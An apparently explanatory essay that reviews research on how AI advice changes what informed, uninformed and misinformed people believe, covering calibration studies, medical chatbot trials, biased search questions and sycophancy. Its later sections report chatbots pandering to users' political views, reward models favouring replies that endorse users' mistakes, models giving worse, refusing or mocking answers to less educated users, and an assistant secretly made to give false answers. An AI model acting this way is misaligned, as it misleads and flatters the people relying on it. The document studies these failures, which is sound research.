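Caplin and colleagues then estimated how much poor calibration limits AI's ability to reduce inequality, which they measured as the difference in predicted accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. This difference was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it, a fall of 34%. They then recalculated the predictions as if everyone had a calibration score of 0. Without AI, the difference barely changed, at 5.80 points, since knowing your limits does not make you better at guessing ages. With AI, it shrank to 2.30 points, 61% below the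 original 5.84. They therefore claim that AI would reduce inequality by nearly twice as much without miscalibration. The effect is so large because people with low ability also tended to be the worst calibrated, so better calibration would help them most.

This calculation assumes that people who learned to be well calibrated would use AI the same way as people who already are. The experiment cannot confirm that, because it randomly assigned the AI but not calibration. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or attentive, and training in calibration might not teach those habits. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, but they did not test whether it would also help people use AI.

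### The same test with radiologists

Guessing ages needs no training, so the result might not apply to experts. Martin, who also worked on the age experiment, looked for the same pattern in data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists judged the probability of up to 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture, and Martin counted a judgement as right if it agreed with a panel of five experts. Average accuracy was only 0.52 points higher with AI. The table shows the change in this gain associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that far from zero if there were no real association, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

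| Traits analysed | Accuracy without AI | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 points (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 points (p = 0.960) |
| Both together | −0.685 points (p = 0.005) | +0.493 points (p = 0.026) |

Martin found that calibration alone did not predict who gained from AI advice. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, however, the better calibrated gained more, and among those with similar calibration, the less accurate gained more. Neither association appeared when each trait was considered alone, because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated (the figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.7). They typically had less room to improve but made better use of advice, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

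The result is also fragile because, with a correlation that strong, few radiologists can have been inaccurate but well calibrated, or the reverse, and the joint analysis depends heavily on those few. The extra 0.493 points is nearly as large as the average gain from AI, but the practical benefit is small, at about one more correct judgement in 200.

The data came from three versions of an experiment, and the link with calibration was statistically significant in only one of them. In that version, the 35 radiologists saw the AI's predictions when they reviewed the same cases a second time, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. Among the 159 radiologists in the largest version, the estimate was similar to the overall one, at 0.481 points, but much less certain (p = 0.174). Two other ways of scoring calibration gave results in the same direction, but neither was significant.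 Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and it shows associations rather than the effect of improving a radiologist's calibration.

Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between skill and benefit in data from the same project, but they may have missed the pattern because they did not take radiologists' confidence into account. However, when Martin repeated the joint analysis on what appear to be the same 140 radiologists, neither trait was significantly associated with the gain. Yu and colleagues also scored performance differently, by the size of the error in each probability instead of by whether answers were right or wrong. It is too early to say that calibration resolves the disagreement.

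The AI's accuracy had a much clearer effect. Yu and colleagues found that the AI reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points when its estimate was within 20 percentage points of the experts'. When the estimate was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by 16.8 points. The radiologists evidently had trouble recognising when the AI was badly wrong. The radiologists who were best without AI generally remained the best with it.

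### When people keep their own view

Perhaps people misuse AI advice because they don't know how good it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this with the photographs from the age experiment. Each of 377 participants estimated the chance that a person was over 21, saw the AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise the estimate. The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over 21 and for people under 21. They told the others nothing about its accuracy.

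The information made almost no difference to how participants used the advice. Both groups left their estimates unchanged 78.6% of the time, and both ended with an accuracy of about 66%, up from about 62% before the advice. When asked at the end how often the AI had been right, those who had been given the figure answered 68% on average and the others 67%, though individual guesses were more accurate among those given the figure, with an average error of 14 points instead of 18.

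Participants often had good reason to keep an estimate, because the AI had agreed with it. But the AI contradicted them in about 37.5% of cases, and they changed their estimates in only 21.4% of all cases. Even if every change followed a disagreement, they kept their estimates in at least two-fifths of the disagreements. If they had always adopted the AI's verdict, they would have been right about 76% of the time.

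People who were nearly certain changed their estimates more than people who were unsure. Participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and then saw the AI give the opposite answer, raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those between 40% and 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, implies that the unsure participants should have moved further. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, someone at 45% should have gone up to about 69%, and someone at 2.5% to only about 7%.

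By that standard, unsure people used the advice too little and nearly certain people used it too much. But the formula works only if the starting estimate is well calibrated, and an overconfident person's 2.5% is too extreme. Kovach and colleagues calculated that revising an estimate was most valuable when the AI contradicted someone who was nearly certain.

Even a revision this large did not change the average participant's answer, since someone who goes from 2.5% to 31.8% still thinks the person is under 21. Confident people can lose a good deal of confidence when an AI contradicts them and still give the same answer. This may explain the different result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which looked at whether people adopted an AI's recommendation when it conflicted with their own choice. In that study, each extra point of confidence before the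 advice was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting it.

Kovach and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to the AI's verdict. Participants gave it more weight if they thought the AI was more accurate, and less if they were more confident in their own judgement. Overconfidence can therefore make a person's initial estimate too extreme and then make them less willing to correct it.

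### When AI replaces "I don't know"

Both age experiments required participants to give an estimate. Outside an experiment, people can also say they don't know, as uninformed users often should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether AI makes people less willing to say so. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

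In one experiment, participants without AI left 44% of the questions unanswered, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. The share of unanswered questions fell in all five experiments, though by different amounts. Among participants who received no reward for accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. In that experiment, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

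| | No reward, no AI | No reward, AI | Reward, no AI | Reward, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2 points | 66 points | 4 points | 56 points |

If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, people without AI were very well calibrated. They did badly and knew they had, like the people who gained most from AI in the age experiment. But in this experiment, AI made people less accurate and much more confident.

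Rewards improved people's accuracy and made them consult the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In the next experiment, which reminded participants of the reward before each question, the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people with the same reward and no AI. People without AI also guessed too much. Because a correct answer won as much as a wrong one lost, answering paid only when they were more likely to be right than wrong, yet fewer than half of the answers they gave were correct in each of the three experiments with rewards.

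In the last experiment, the AI's suggestion appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. When there were no rewards, 38% of responses were wrong without the AI and 92% were wrong with it. About 33 points of that increase correspond to the fall in "I don't know" answers, and the other 20 to the fall in correct ones. At least 73% of the answers that would have been right without the AI became wrong, a much higher harm rate than in the age experiment. Many of those answers were probably weak memories or lucky guesses, which people give up easily.

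These experiments show that people readily replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer from an AI. They cannot show whether AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Only two of the 18 prepared suggestions used in four of the experiments clearly matched an answer the researchers accepted as correct. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 11%, close to what participants with AI scored. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People who consulted one of those models might well have become more accurate.

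Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' behaviour cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That doesn't quite follow, because whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what you can know about it, and nobody had told participants that the AI would fail these questions. People who had found AI reliable elsewhere had some reason to accept its answers. The effect of rewards is better evidence that participants were careless. The AI's suggestions were the same with and without rewards, but participants relied on them less when mistakes cost money, so some must have had doubts that they would otherwise have ignored.

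Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave that secretly varied whether an AI was right. Here too, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became more confident, even though they became less accurate. They accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Good advice can make people overconfident too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four.

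### Who has most to gain from advice

Misinformed users are confident in wrong answers, so they have the most to gain from good advice but see the least reason to take it. Suppose someone is 95% sure of a false answer to a question with two options, and an AI that is right 76% of the time disagrees. If the user's confidence were justified, there would be only a 14% chance that the AI was right, and it would make sense to ignore it. The user's mistake is being 95% sure, not how they weigh the advice, and telling them that the AI is right 76% of the time does not correct it. On this reasoning, they should change their answer only if they believe that the AI is right more than 95% of the time.

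Real people are less rigid than that. The participants who were nearly certain still raised their estimates from 2.5% to 31.8%. But they had no attachment to their views about strangers' ages, and someone who has believed a false claim for years may change their mind less.

Uninformed users have no firm belief to weigh against the AI's advice, so whether they end up informed or misinformed depends mostly on how reliable the AI is, as the film questions suggest. It is unclear how long such false beliefs last. Marcoccia and colleagues did not question anyone again, and Graham found in surveys that many people don't stick to their confident wrong answers for more than a few weeks.

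The table shows how this could change the gaps between users. In this example, uninformed users follow the AI 90% of the time when it contradicts their guess, while informed and misinformed users do so only 20% of the time. These rates are invented, and the questions again have two possible answers.

| Starting belief | Right before help | Right after help, AI 90% accurate | Right after help, AI 10% accurate |
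|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| Uninformed | 50% | 86% | 14% |
| Misinformed | 0% | 18% | 2% |

With the good AI, the gap between informed and uninformed users falls from 50 points to 12. The gap between informed and misinformed users falls only from 100 points to 80, and uninformed users' lead over misinformed users grows from 50 points to 68. With the bad AI, most uninformed users end up wrong, and their gap with informed users grows to 68 points. A study that grouped uninformed and misinformed users together as people who don't know the answer would miss most of these differences.

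## How users' questions shape the answers they get

Users decide what to ask an AI and what to tell it, so the same AI may give a good answer to one person and a bad answer to another with the same problem. The examples so far were based on the assumption that an AI is equally accurate for everyone.

A false belief can affect what users ask, which facts they supply and how they read the answer, even when nothing the AI writes is false. Suppose someone with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck believes the cause is stress. They might ask how to relieve a stress headache instead of what their symptoms could mean, and leave out the stiff neck because it seems unrelated. The AI then gives advice on stress headaches and perhaps adds that a sudden, severe headache can be an emergency. The user, still sure that the cause is stress, skips that warning.

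Uninformed users may also leave out important facts, but by accident, like the entrepreneur who doesn't know which details of the business matter.

### What happened when people asked about symptoms

Medicine is a good place to look for these problems because many people now use AI before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had asked chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to seek care.

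In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these problems at home. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The control group's score for naming conditions in the table comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

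| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using AI | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used AI were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The AI mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations on average, ranging from 65.7% to 73.2% depending on the model. This was roughly 26 percentage points lower than when it had the full description, because it worked from what the user told it instead. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

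The second loss was larger, partly because the AI's suggestions were hard to choose between. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, little better than picking from the AI's suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the AI needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited what the AI was likely to discuss.

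The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The AI told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Users cannot easily learn to ask better questions if they cannot predict which words will matter.

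The participants were acting out a problem, so they had less reason to be careful than people who were really ill. The models also date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. But Bean and colleagues point out that greater knowledge may not help if users still leave out symptoms or misread the answer. Standard tests of medical AI can miss this problem because they supply a complete description of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage these tests skip, in which a patient puts the problem into words.

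### When the AI already has the facts

People need to explain much less if the AI has access to the relevant material. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about the contents of YouTube videos. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that used Gemini 3 Flash and had access to the same videos. In the last of three rounds, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to give some of these participants plausible but false answers.

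Participants often answered without watching the part of the video that contained the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for the longer videos (one to five minutes). Some figures are calculated from the published differences.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86.2% | 49.6% | 36.6 points |
| Helpful AI | 93.3% | 85.0% | 8.3 points |
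| AI giving false answers | about 81% | about 20% | about 61 points |

The helpful assistant closed most of the gap between people who had seen the evidence and people who had not. When the assistant gave false answers, the gap was much wider than without AI, because people who had watched the relevant part could usually tell the answer was wrong. Participants chose what to watch, so those who watched more may also have been more careful in other ways. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, misleading or absent.

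The contrast with the medical trial suggests that AI helps uninformed users most when they don't have to work out what to tell it. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A question about a video usually has one short answer, while a user given a list of possible illnesses has more to judge.

### When the AI asks the questions

Doctors ask about symptoms that patients may not know are important, and an AI can do the same. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The researchers designed the other four to get more information from the user before giving a final diagnosis.

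The researchers counted the AI as accurate if its five most likely diagnoses included the one that the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The versions that asked for more information were 27.57% more accurate on average than the user-guided version. Their accuracy did not differ significantly whether they followed a standard list of medical questions or chose their own.

This suggests that an assistant can recover much of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the AI's diagnosis, not what users then believed or did. In the medical trial, the larger loss came after the AI had answered.

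Questions from an assistant may even make users less careful at that later stage. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with firm requirements, such as choosing a flat or having a smart lock fitted. In one group, the assistant asked two questions about the participant's preferences before answering, while in the other it answered straight away. Everyone received one good answer and two that each broke a requirement.

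Users who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants a professional to fit a lock, then recommend one who cannot come before the user's deadline. The answer matches the preference the user has just stated, so the missed deadline is easy to overlook.

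The design cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving an answer that better matched the participant's preferences. It is also unclear how well people can catch such mistakes under any conditions. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error, even though participants could check the sources. Yet 143 of the 180 people in the main experiment said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI.

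### Searching for what you already believe

In the medical trial, participants had no particular reason to favour one diagnosis, but people with a prior belief may ask questions that lean towards it. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this tendency, with 9,906 participants in total.

In one set of studies, participants wrote search terms on subjects such as caffeine, crime or nuclear energy. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned towards one side, depending on the subject. People's beliefs predicted which way their terms leaned, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, in a study where participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of the people in that study said they wanted to confirm what they already believed,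 so most of the bias seems to have been unintentional.

To test whether wording changes beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six subjects. When people saw identical results under different terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the difference came from the results rather than the wording itself. The assigned search could also change what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

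The researchers repeated the test with answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). These answers briefly acknowledged the opposing view, but people who read answers to opposite questions still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy.

These experiments show the effect a one-sided question can have, but most participants had not chosen their question. A study of 751 people gives better evidence of what happens when people ask their own. Half searched Google for the health effects of caffeine in their own words, and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a one-point difference in belief between people before the search was associated with a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the shared, broader term.

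People who started with different views ended up closer together even after their own searches, although some of that is probably regression to the mean. The broader search brought them somewhat closer still. Most of the remaining disagreement had little to do with how people phrased their searches. The researchers estimated that the direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64. However, caffeine is a mild subject, and people may slant their questions more when they feel strongly.

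Leung and Urminsky then tried to reduce the effect. A second search did not help. When people considered beforehand how the opposite search term might have affected them, the difference between the two sides fell by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on the belief scale.

A chatbot can broaden its answers without any effort from users. In one study, 793 people wrote their own question about how age affects mental abilities, and a chatbot gave either the most relevant answer or a balanced one that covered several viewpoints. People who received the balanced answer became more positive about ageing, with an average rating of 3.98 instead of 3.40, and found the answer just as useful and relevant. The researchers could not tell whether the new beliefs were more accurate, because they had no correct rating to compare them with. On a question with a well-established answer, giving both sides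 equal space could mislead users.

### Questions that assume something false

A question has a false presupposition when it takes something untrue for granted. Someone who asks "Why do vaccines cause autism?" assumes that they do, so a helpful answer must correct that assumption. If the AI instead explains how vaccines might cause autism, it gives a misinformed user new reasons to believe the claim, and may persuade an uninformed user who picked it up without much thought.

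Some users ask loaded questions. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 US adults to gather information from ChatGPT for a discussion with neighbours. One participant asked it, "Why do you defend illegal immigration?" Another wanted convincing material to show other people how awful artificial sweeteners are. The second request is hard to answer well because an assistant can fulfil it by collecting only the evidence against sweeteners.

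A test of a health assistant shows that a misleading account can strongly affect its answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 60 written cases based on 30 medical scenarios. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether the case included a cue that might lead the AI to underestimate the problem. They compared the AI's advice with the level of care doctors had agreed on.

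Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarises the 960 responses. When the symptoms were played down, the odds that the AI would recommend less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. For example, if that chance would otherwise have been 10%, this increase in the odds would raise it to about 57%. The AI recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies overall.

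Playing down symptoms differs somewhat from asking a question that presupposes something false. The AI cannot examine the patient, so it has some reason to take "it's probably nothing" as evidence that the pain is mild, but it can check a claim about vaccines against what it has learned. A model that fails the medical test might therefore still reject a well-known myth. The medical result matters most for users who are wrong about their own circumstances, which the AI cannot check independently.

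### Answers that depend on who is asking

An AI may answer two people differently even if they ask the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. The imaginary users differed in education, fluency in English and country of origin. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

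On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no description of the user. Differences on the science questions were smaller and less consistent, and GPT-4's were not significant for less educated users. Accuracy fell most when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it had no user description. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.74% of the time.

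Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already think. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed.

All three models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones. The newer test of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to getting care, which is mildly reassuring, but it did not vary education or fluency. The imaginary users were also exaggerated, since few people begin with a paragraph about their schooling, although an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may learn about it anyway.

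The accuracy gap could still narrow if weaker users get worse answers. Take the earlier example of two groups that start at 80% and 40% and follow the AI in half of their disagreements with it. If the AI is right 90% of the time for both, the gap falls to 20 points. If it is right only 80% of the time for the weaker group, that group ends at 60% instead of 65%, and the gap falls to 25 points. On these assumptions, the gap grows only if the AI's answers to the weaker group are less accurate by more than the original gap of 40 points. Claude's extra refusals come to about seven points. Unequal answers are unfair in any case, but an effect of this size would only make the gap narrow less.

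Political views may matter more, because an assistant that adapts to them can give opposite answers to people on opposite sides. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The researchers had other AI models play users with various political outlooks. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots over several turns, but never stated their ideology.

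The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest with users who held extreme views. This is a form of sycophancy, and on factual questions it is worst for misinformed users, because the chatbot moves towards their errors instead of correcting them, while informed users still get answers closer to the truth.

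Researchers can use simulated users to run hundreds of comparable conversations, which gives good evidence of how a chatbot responds to a certain kind of message. Simulations can't show how often real people write such messages, or whether a real person would notice the flattery, argue with it or believe it. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models and found that these simulated patients did much better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients also varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it.

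*AI Pandering* also examines WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to check whether chatbots adopt users' framing there too. Using real logs avoids the problem of artificial users, but the logs do not record what people believed before and after their conversations. Measuring how a chatbot's agreement affects beliefs requires experiments with real people.

### Who asks at all

People also differ in how skilfully they use an assistant. Xue and colleagues looked for eight recommended techniques, such as asking ChatGPT to take on a role or to reason step by step. Only 19.1% of participants used any of them, and those who did tended to be more educated. The study did not measure whether the techniques made the answers more accurate. They may matter less as models get better at interpreting plain questions, though no technique can supply a symptom that the user has left out.

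Some people do not use an assistant even when a task calls for one. In *Opting out of generative AI*, Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski (2026) randomly assigned 1,636 people to look something up with Perplexity (an AI search tool), to look it up with an ordinary search engine, or to do neither. They counted people as avoiding the task if they abandoned the survey or gave unrelated responses. In the Perplexity group, 51% avoided the task, compared with 30.9% in the search group and 16.8% in the control group. Among less educated people assigned to Perplexity, about 74.4% did.

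Not all of the people who dropped out were rejecting AI, since some gave up even when they had nothing to look up. But education still predicted avoidance after the researchers accounted for attitudes towards technology and other traits. This avoidance is a problem for experiments on AI as well as for equal access. If three-quarters of less educated people drop out when asked to use an AI tool, those who remain may be unusually willing or able to use it, and a study of them may overstate how much AI narrows the gap.

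Surveys of ordinary use, as Cruces and colleagues noted, also find that people with more education use AI more. A large difference in use might matter little if the AI helps only slightly, but it can undo most of the levelling if the AI helps a lot. In the example above, if everyone uses an AI that is right 90% of the time, the two groups end at 85% and 65%, a gap of 20 points. If three-quarters of the stronger group use it but only a quarter of the weaker group do, the groups average 83.75% and 46.25%, a gap of 37.5 points.

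## Why an agreeable assistant might entrench false beliefs

An assistant that tends to agree with its users could make them surer of false beliefs, even if they reason well and it tells them nothing untrue. Two recent mathematical models lead to this conclusion. A third leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that people who expect flattery can correct for it and end up with beliefs closer to each other's. The results differ because the models use different assumptions about assistants and users, so which result applies depends largely on which assumptions are realistic.

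### What sycophancy is and where it comes from

Sycophancy includes agreement, validation and flattery that come at the expense of accuracy or balance. For factual questions, *Pander Score* (2026) defines it more strictly, as support for a claim that depends on the view the user seems to hold, apart from any new evidence the user has supplied. By this definition, an assistant is sycophantic if it changes its answer because the user sounds sure, but not if it does so because the user shows it a good study.

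A sycophantic answer can be true. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic when affirming the user replaces independent judgement, but does not count warmth, politeness or genuine agreement. An assistant could therefore be sycophantic if it lists five true arguments for a user's plan and leaves out five equally good ones against it.

Assistants are agreeable partly because they are trained on people's ratings. Developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the assistant to write answers that score well. If people prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and training makes the assistant agree more often.

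*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured how often reward models favor replies that endorse a user's mistake. The researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, then scored 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger pool made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions but less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore teach an assistant to correct people as well as to flatter them. One possible reason that endorsing a mistake sometimes scores higher, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggested, is that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. This would make widespread misconceptions especially hard to train away.

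Approval may not fully explain why assistants agree with users' false beliefs. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that came with a wrong answer from the user. The models followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the reply. They followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, even more often than they followed users. On this account, the models give too much weight to any claim they are given, including the user's.

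A company might also have a commercial reason to make its assistant agreeable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a company that wants its assistant to look more reliable than it is. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, because bold answers look well informed. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does better by moving some answers towards what users already believe. Such users would also tend not to catch the answers that confirm their mistakes.

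### The amplification argument

The argument that sycophancy entrenches false beliefs goes like this:

1. A user reveals a view, and the assistant selects or invents evidence that fits it.
2. The user treats this evidence as independent of what they said.
3. The user becomes more confident, whether or not the view is true.
4. The user then states the view more firmly or more often, and the assistant supplies more support.

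Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this loop "bidirectional belief amplification". They compare it to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric phenomenon of two people sharing and reinforcing the same delusion. They also simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Like other simulations with AI users, this one tests how the chatbot replies, not how people react to those replies.

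There is good evidence that assistants often follow a user's stated view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests of seven model families in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. It is much less certain that users treat this agreement as independent evidence.

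### When the evidence comes from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths set out to show that sycophancy can mislead even an unbiased user. In their model, a user weighs several hypotheses and updates by Bayes' rule. The user tells the assistant one hypothesis, chosen at random in proportion to how likely the user thinks each one is. An impartial assistant would ignore this and reply with evidence from the real world, so the user would gradually approach the truth. The sycophantic assistant replies with the kind of evidence expected if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the evidence came from the world.

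Let *P*(*H*) be the probability the user gives to a hypothesis *H*, and *P*(*D* | *H*) the probability of seeing evidence *D* if *H* is true. After seeing *D*, the user's new belief in *H* is

*P*(*D* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

where *P*(*D*) is how often the user expects to see *D*, averaged over all the hypotheses. To find the average new belief across many such users, we multiply this by how often the assistant really shows *D*, then add up the results for every possible *D*. But the assistant takes its evidence from whichever hypothesis the user names, and users name each one as often as they believe it. The assistant therefore shows *D* exactly as often as users expect, and the two *P*(*D*) terms cancel:

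average new belief = Σ *P*(*D* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) = *P*(*H*)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible pieces of evidence add up to 1. The average belief does not change, however much evidence people have seen.

Suppose a sleep supplement does nothing, but 1,000 people each think there is a 60% chance it works. They believe 80% of reviews would be positive if it worked and 20% if it didn't. Each person tells an assistant what they think and gets one review in reply. A positive review raises their belief to 86%, and a negative one lowers it to 27%.

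| Assistant | People shown a positive review | People shown a negative review | Average belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 200 | 800 | 39% |
| Sycophantic | 560 | 440 | 60% |

With the sycophantic assistant, 600 people say that the supplement works, and 80% of them see a positive review. The other 400 say that it doesn't, and 20% of them see one. That makes 480 + 80 = 560 positive reviews. The average belief that the supplement works stays at 60%, but it rises to 74% among those who said it works and falls to 39% among those who said it doesn't, even though everyone started with the same belief and the groups differed only in what they happened to say.

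The split grows if people repeat themselves. Someone who keeps saying that the supplement works, and sees four positive reviews and one negative, becomes 99% sure. If everyone instead says whatever they currently find plausible and the exchange goes on long enough, about 600 people become nearly certain that it works and about 400 that it doesn't, the same numbers as said each thing at the start. In this model, sycophancy stops people from learning and makes them overconfident without pushing the group towards falsehood.

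Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Before each new guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone had guessed "numbers going up by two", 8-10-12 would fit the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it, though both fit the real rule.

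| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
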